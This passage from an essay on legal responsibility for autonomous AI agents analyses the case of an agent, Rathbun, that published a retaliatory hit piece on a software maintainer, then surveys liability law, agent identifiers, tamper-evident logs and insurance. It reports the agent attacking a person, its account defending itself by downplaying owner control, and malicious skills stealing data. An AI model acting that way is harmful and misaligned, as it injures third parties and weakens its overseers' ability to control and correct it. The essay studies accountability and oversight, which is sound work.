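Rathbun's owner had the most control, and could have stopped this post by reading each one before it was published. The owner could also have made the personality file read-only, as *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* did with OpenClaw a few months later.

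Shambaugh argues in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked on their websites. Even if he is right, a refusal there is weak evidence of how the same models behave inside an agent. A reader of his blog objected that an owner who wanted the attack would have asked for an emotional argument against discrimination, which sounds harmless. Rathbun's standing instruction to blog about its work sounds even more harmless. Because the owner kept switching models, each developer could have seen only part of what led to the attack. If an owner runs an open-weight model on a personal computer, no company can refuse the request.

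Developers of agent software set its defaults. OpenClaw could, for example, hold every public post as a draft until the owner approves it. A programmer who commented on Shambaugh's account says that his own competing software works this way. This matters legally because American courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible when they decide whether a product was defective. OpenClaw's developers could reply that people install it to avoid approving every step, but requiring approval only for public posts would leave the rest of the agent's work as automatic as before.

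Nobody has linked a skill to Rathbun's attack, but skills have caused harm elsewhere. *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* (MacCleery, 2026) describes skills that looked legitimate but stole data and emptied cryptocurrency wallets. Whoever writes such a skill knows what it will do, so responsibility is easy to assign if anyone can find them. Moltbook's skill makes agents fetch Moltbook's checklist, although MacCleery writes that OpenClaw itself fetches new instructions from the internet every four hours and executes them. The platform operator writes the checklist, so if one of its instructions caused harm, OpenClaw's developers would have a good argument that they had nothing to do with it.

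In Rathbun's case the platform operator was GitHub, because the agent used GitHub to submit code and publish its blog. GitHub could not have read the post before it appeared. GitHub could have acted once Shambaugh complained, but he asked it to leave the account in place as a public record.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article on machines that learn. His argument applies to Rathbun as follows:

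1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control what led to it.
2. The owner did not choose the attack or know about it beforehand, and the model's developer knew even less.
3. The agent cannot bear responsibility, since it has no property to pay damages from and punishment means nothing to it.
4. So nobody is responsible, although someone has suffered harm.

The agent's account later defended itself with a version of this argument in a comment that Shambaugh quotes. It wrote that an employer can warn or dismiss a human subordinate, while an owner can do little more than add a note to an agent's prompt. In fact, the owner could have taken away the agent's access to the blog, required approval for posts, or shut it down. The account also claimed that a boss who gives a warning only after the misconduct is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand,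 but failing to give an obvious warning in time would normally make a boss more responsible.

The best reply to Matthias concerns the first step of his argument. Someone who lets a large dog run loose does not choose whom it bites and may never have seen it bite, but can foresee that it might. The owner only has to foresee the kind of harm, and it was foreseeable that a program posting opinionated pieces to a blog without an editor might publish something unfair about a real person. The program's owner also chose to run it unattended and to tell it not to ask.

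Courts and publishers have already dealt with false statements by machines in this way. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. The news site Ars Technica, in its article about the attack on Shambaugh, attributed quotations to him that an AI had invented. Nobody at the site had chosen to publish false quotations either, but readers knew whom to blame. The reporter apologised, and the site admitted the error and withdrew the article.

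The reply has a limit, because some harm happens even when an owner takes reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the usual idea of negligence in 1947 as an inequality. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that reading a post before publication takes an owner five minutes, worth $2.50, and that a damaging post costs its target $20,000. If one post in 1,000 is damaging, the expected loss per post is $20 and the owner should have read it. If the figure is one in 100,000, the expected loss is only 20 cents. The owner was then not negligent by this test, and the target bears the whole $20,000.

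The remaining gap concerns who pays, and a legislature can close it without finding anyone to blame. Under strict liability, the person who runs an activity pays for the harm it causes even if they took care, as keepers of wild animals generally do. The main objection is that careful owners would also have to pay, and some might stop running useful agents. That objection doesn't apply to Rathbun's owner, because nobody was reading the posts and the owner had seen the agent's reports of trouble.

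### Harm from many agents

Both arguments assume one agent and one harmful act. Suppose instead that a popular post recommends a small program maintained by one volunteer. Five hundred agents read the post, and each sends the volunteer one polite, relevant question. At two minutes each, the answers take the volunteer almost 17 hours. No message breaks a rule, and each owner would have been happy to approve the one their agent sent.

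Here the reply to Matthias is much weaker. Deploying an agent was still a choice, but each owner's choice took up only two minutes of the maintainer's time. If one owner had not deployed an agent, the maintainer would still have received 499 questions. An owner would also have needed to know about the other agents to foresee the result. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. Agents make the problem easier to produce, because many of them read the same feed and follow the same checklist within the same half hour.

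Whoever can see the total can still be held responsible. If the agents send their questions through one platform, its operator can count the messages to each recipient. A limit of 20 a day would reduce the maintainer's work to 40 minutes a day. The operator can foresee such floods far better than any owner and can set the limit with little effort. Someone who wrote a shared file is in a similar position if a line in it made all the agents ask.

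But if the agents use ordinary email, no platform operator sees more than a few of the messages, so the gap is real. A fund that all owners pay into could compensate the maintainer, but somebody would have to set it up before the harm occurred.

A court could also divide the loss. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, although she could not show which company had made the pills. Each maker's share of the damages depended on its share of the market. By analogy, a person who ran five of the 500 agents would pay 1 percent. The analogy is imperfect because every maker in *Sindell* had allegedly sold a dangerous drug, while each agent here sent an acceptable message. The court would also need to know who owns the agents.

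A large number of agents does not by itself obscure who is responsible for them. The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 all belonged to OpenAI, so that company had to answer for all of them.

EDRM's *Moltbook and the Rise of AI Agent Networks* (2026), a commentary for legal and data professionals, considers an agent that finds confidential client data in a local file and posts it. The commentary warns that this could be a data breach under European privacy law whether a person or a program sent the data, and that accountability becomes hard to establish if another agent's post triggered the disclosure. The company still made a risky choice by giving its agent both the client files and a public account. If the other post contained a deliberate trick, its author shares the blame, but the company would have to find that author to recover any money.

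### The law in October 2026

The rules that apply to agents come from contract, regulation and liability law. Courts have had few chances to apply them to an agent that acts unprompted on a forum.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Force | Untested question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook's terms of March 2026 | Owners who accept them | Binding as a contract | Are owners "solely responsible" for acts that Moltbook's own checklist prompted? |
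| EU AI Act | Providers and professional deployers | Binding, with duties that start at different dates | Which duties cover a general-purpose agent that mostly addresses other agents? |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some other businesses in the supply chain | National law must follow it by 9 December 2026 | When does behaviour that an agent acquired after its sale count as a defect? |
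| California's AB 316 | Defendants who developed, modified or used AI | Binding since 1 January 2026 | How far can a defendant still argue that the act was unforeseeable? |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary | Will courts use it to judge what care was reasonable? |

Within days of Meta's purchase, Moltbook replaced five simple rules with a long legal document. Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook* quotes the central clause, which is printed in capitals. It makes users "solely responsible" for their agents' acts and omissions and gives the agents no legal standing. According to Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios*, owners are responsible however much they control or supervise the agent, and whatever they intended or knew. The earlier rules had leaned towards making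 the agents responsible for what they posted, which left an injured person with nobody to claim from.

The new clause addresses the responsibility gap by contract, but it binds only Moltbook and the owners who agreed to it. A person defamed by an agent has not agreed to it, so the clause cannot cancel that person's claim against Meta. Meta has a stronger defence in Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for content that someone else provides. The protection does not cover content that the website helped to create, and a plaintiff could argue that Moltbook does this because its checklist prompts agents to post. General encouragement to post would probably not be enough to remove the protection, but a checklist line that suggested a particular false claim might be.

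It is also unclear who accepted the terms for an unclaimed agent, because a program cannot normally bind a person who never authorised it to agree to anything.

The EU AI Act places duties on providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and on deployers, who use one under their own authority. Its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Rathbun's owner, who describes running the agent as a private experiment, would probably not count as a deployer, but a company that ran the same agent for publicity would.

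The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Deployers must assign a competent person to oversee these systems and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. These duties have not taken effect yet, and an agent that chats on a forum would rarely count as high-risk. Article 50, most of which has applied since August 2026, is more relevant. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. Deployers who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption for free and open-source software does not cover Article 50, so OpenClaw cannot rely on it there.

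Breaking these rules can lead to a fine, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after its release when judging whether it was defective. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product through updates remains responsible for defects that the updates introduce. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

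The directive would still do little for Shambaugh. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not damage to reputation or purely financial loss. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include OpenClaw, though a company that built OpenClaw into a product it sells would not be exempt. The directive better suits cases such as a commercial agent deleting a family's photographs.

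California's AB 316 adds one section to the state's Civil Code, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). An analysis for the California Legislature explains that no earlier statute had addressed this defence, so judges would have had to work it out case by case. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law as a simple guardrail that will remain useful as the technology changes.

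The law firm Baker Botts rightly calls the prohibition narrow. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of an ordinary claim, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If California law applied to Rathbun's owner, the defence "the agent did it by itself" would fail, but the owner could make the same argument in a form the law permits by saying "I could not have foreseen that it would attack anyone." How much AB 316 changes will depend on how specific a harm courts expect a defendant to have foreseen. Owners would usually lose if courts asked only whether they could have foreseen an unfair post about somebody, but would usually win if courts asked whether they could have foreseen a retaliatory post about a software maintainer.

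When several agents are involved, an owner cannot shift blame to another agent as such, because the section refers to the fault of a "person or entity". To use evidence of someone else's fault, the owner would have to identify a person or company behind the other agent.

Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026, six days before Moltbook opened. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses deploying agents. Its four parts cover upfront limits on risk, meaningful human accountability, technical controls and user responsibilities. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for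 what their agents do. The framework therefore gives victims no new legal claim, but it could still help them, since a company that ignored well-known public guidance would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

For an attack like Rathbun's, the most useful law is still defamation law. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove that someone published a false statement of fact about them, that it harmed their reputation, and that the publisher was at least negligent. Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but no court has ruled on that. The more immediate obstacle to a lawsuit is that he doesn't know the owner's name.

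### Finding the owner

Shambaugh describes the agent as untraceable, which overstates the difficulty. GitHub holds account details and login records, and the companies behind the models may hold payment details. Shambaugh himself found clues about the owner's location and background, but kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt. In the United States, a person can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a website to disclose its records. Courts usually require the plaintiff to show first that the claim has some merit. The process is slow and expensive, and may lead only to a false name or an address in another country.

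Shambaugh wants laws on identifying agents, tracing their ownership and holding owners liable, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. A platform can begin by verifying ownership. Moltbook asks owners to confirm an email address and post a code on X, but by October they had done this for only about 7 percent of its registered agents. An X account doesn't need a real name, so although Moltbook can contact or ban a verified owner, verification isn't enough to tell a victim whom to sue.

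A person can prove control of an agent and remain anonymous. Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to own Rathbun to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone with access to the account could do both. A successful check would show that the person controls the account now, but not that their story about what happened before the attack is true.

### Agent identifiers

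In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed making agents easier to oversee through identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would show people and services that they are dealing with an agent, and could link to information about the system and those responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) broadens this to shared systems outside the agents. These would attribute an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. One would bind an agent to a legal identity, and another would let people undo its actions.

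An identifier that protects the owner's privacy could work like a car's number plate:

1. A registrar checks the owner's identity and records a public key for the agent. The matching private key stays on the owner's machine.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each post.
3. The platform checks the signature with the public key and displays the agent's identifier beside the post.
4. If the post causes serious harm, a court can order the registrar to reveal the owner's name.

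Signing posts would also have limited the damage from Moltbook's open database, which exposed the agents' access keys. An impostor could not have used a list of public keys, because signing a post requires the private key. But a signature proves only that somebody used the private key. A thief could still steal it from the owner's computer, and an owner could falsely claim that this had happened.

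Standards bodies are working on parts of this problem. The Web Bot Auth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is designing a way for automated programs to sign their requests to websites. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026 and asked for comments on how organisations should identify and authorise them. These projects should help a website recognise a company's software. Tying a hobbyist's agent to a legally responsible person is harder, because somebody has to check the person's identity and pay for the check.

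For identifiers to work, websites must also refuse agents that lack one. OpenClaw is open source, so owners can remove any identification feature from their copy. An agent without an identifier could still pretend to be human, so sites that want to exclude it might start asking their human users for identification too.

### Records of what happened

Even a victim who knows the owner's name may be unable to show whether the owner directed the act. Shambaugh could see only Rathbun's public activity on GitHub. The messages, the versions of the personality file and the model's output were on a machine the owner controlled, and the owner could have edited them before publishing anything.

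A hash chain makes later edits detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text and that changes if any character of the text changes. For each log entry, the software calculates

h(n) = hash of entry n together with h(n − 1)

Changing the tenth entry would change every code from the tenth onwards. If the agent sends its latest code to the platform once an hour, the owner can no longer rewrite the previous day unnoticed. The platform receives only codes, so it learns nothing about the owner's files or conversations. In a dispute, the owner can hand the log to a court, which recalculates the codes and compares them with those the platform received.

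An owner can get around this method by deleting the whole log, or by typing the incriminating instruction into a separate program that keeps no record. A court could hold a missing log against the owner, but only if owners had a duty to keep one. Storing the logs would be inexpensive, since an agent that wakes 48 times a day and records 80 kilobytes each time produces about 1.4 gigabytes a year.

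The larger problem is privacy. A full log of a personal assistant contains the owner's email, health questions and finances, along with messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. Six months of such logs would attract thieves and could expose owners in lawsuits that have nothing to do with the agent. Logging only the agent's public actions and the instructions and files that led to them would help, but it may leave out a private message that caused an attack.

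### Deposits and insurance

A name and a complete log don't guarantee payment if the owner has no money, but a deposit sets some aside in advance. One reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that software projects charge an agent the equivalent of $100 in bitcoin for each contribution. Another wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from somebody.

A refundable deposit mainly discourages large fleets. At $20 per agent, a person with one agent ties up $20, while a person with 5,000 ties up $100,000. The deposit does much less to compensate victims. If one agent in 10,000 causes $50,000 of harm in a year, its $20 deposit covers 0.04 percent of the loss. Insurance is better suited to rare, large losses because it spreads them across all agents, at an average of $5 per agent per year in this example, before the insurer's expenses and profit.

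An insurer would need to know how often such losses occur, and agents are too new for reliable figures. It would also need to tell careful owners from careless ones. If everyone paid the same premium, owners who read their agents' posts would subsidise those who don't, and insured owners would have less reason to take care. An insurer could charge less to owners who require approval before publication, and check the logs to confirm that they do. Agents that share a model or a checklist may also fail on the same day, and thousands of simultaneous claims could bankrupt a small insurer.

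These costs fall hardest on people who do little harm. Suppose an identity check costs $10, insurance $15 and the deposit $20. A company would hardly notice, but a student who wants to try one agent for a weekend might give up or use a site with no such rules. Anonymity also protects owners with good reasons to hide, such as a dissident who publishes through an agent. A registrar's list of names would be valuable to the government the dissident is hiding from, even if the registrar promised to release names only on a court's order.

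A platform operator could reduce these burdens by matching its requirements to the harm an agent could do. An agent that only reads might need no identification, one that posts a few times a day might need a pseudonymous identifier, and one that sends money or writes to strangers might need a verified owner and insurance. Rathbun would be hard to place in such a scheme, because it needed only a blog and a single post to do its damage.
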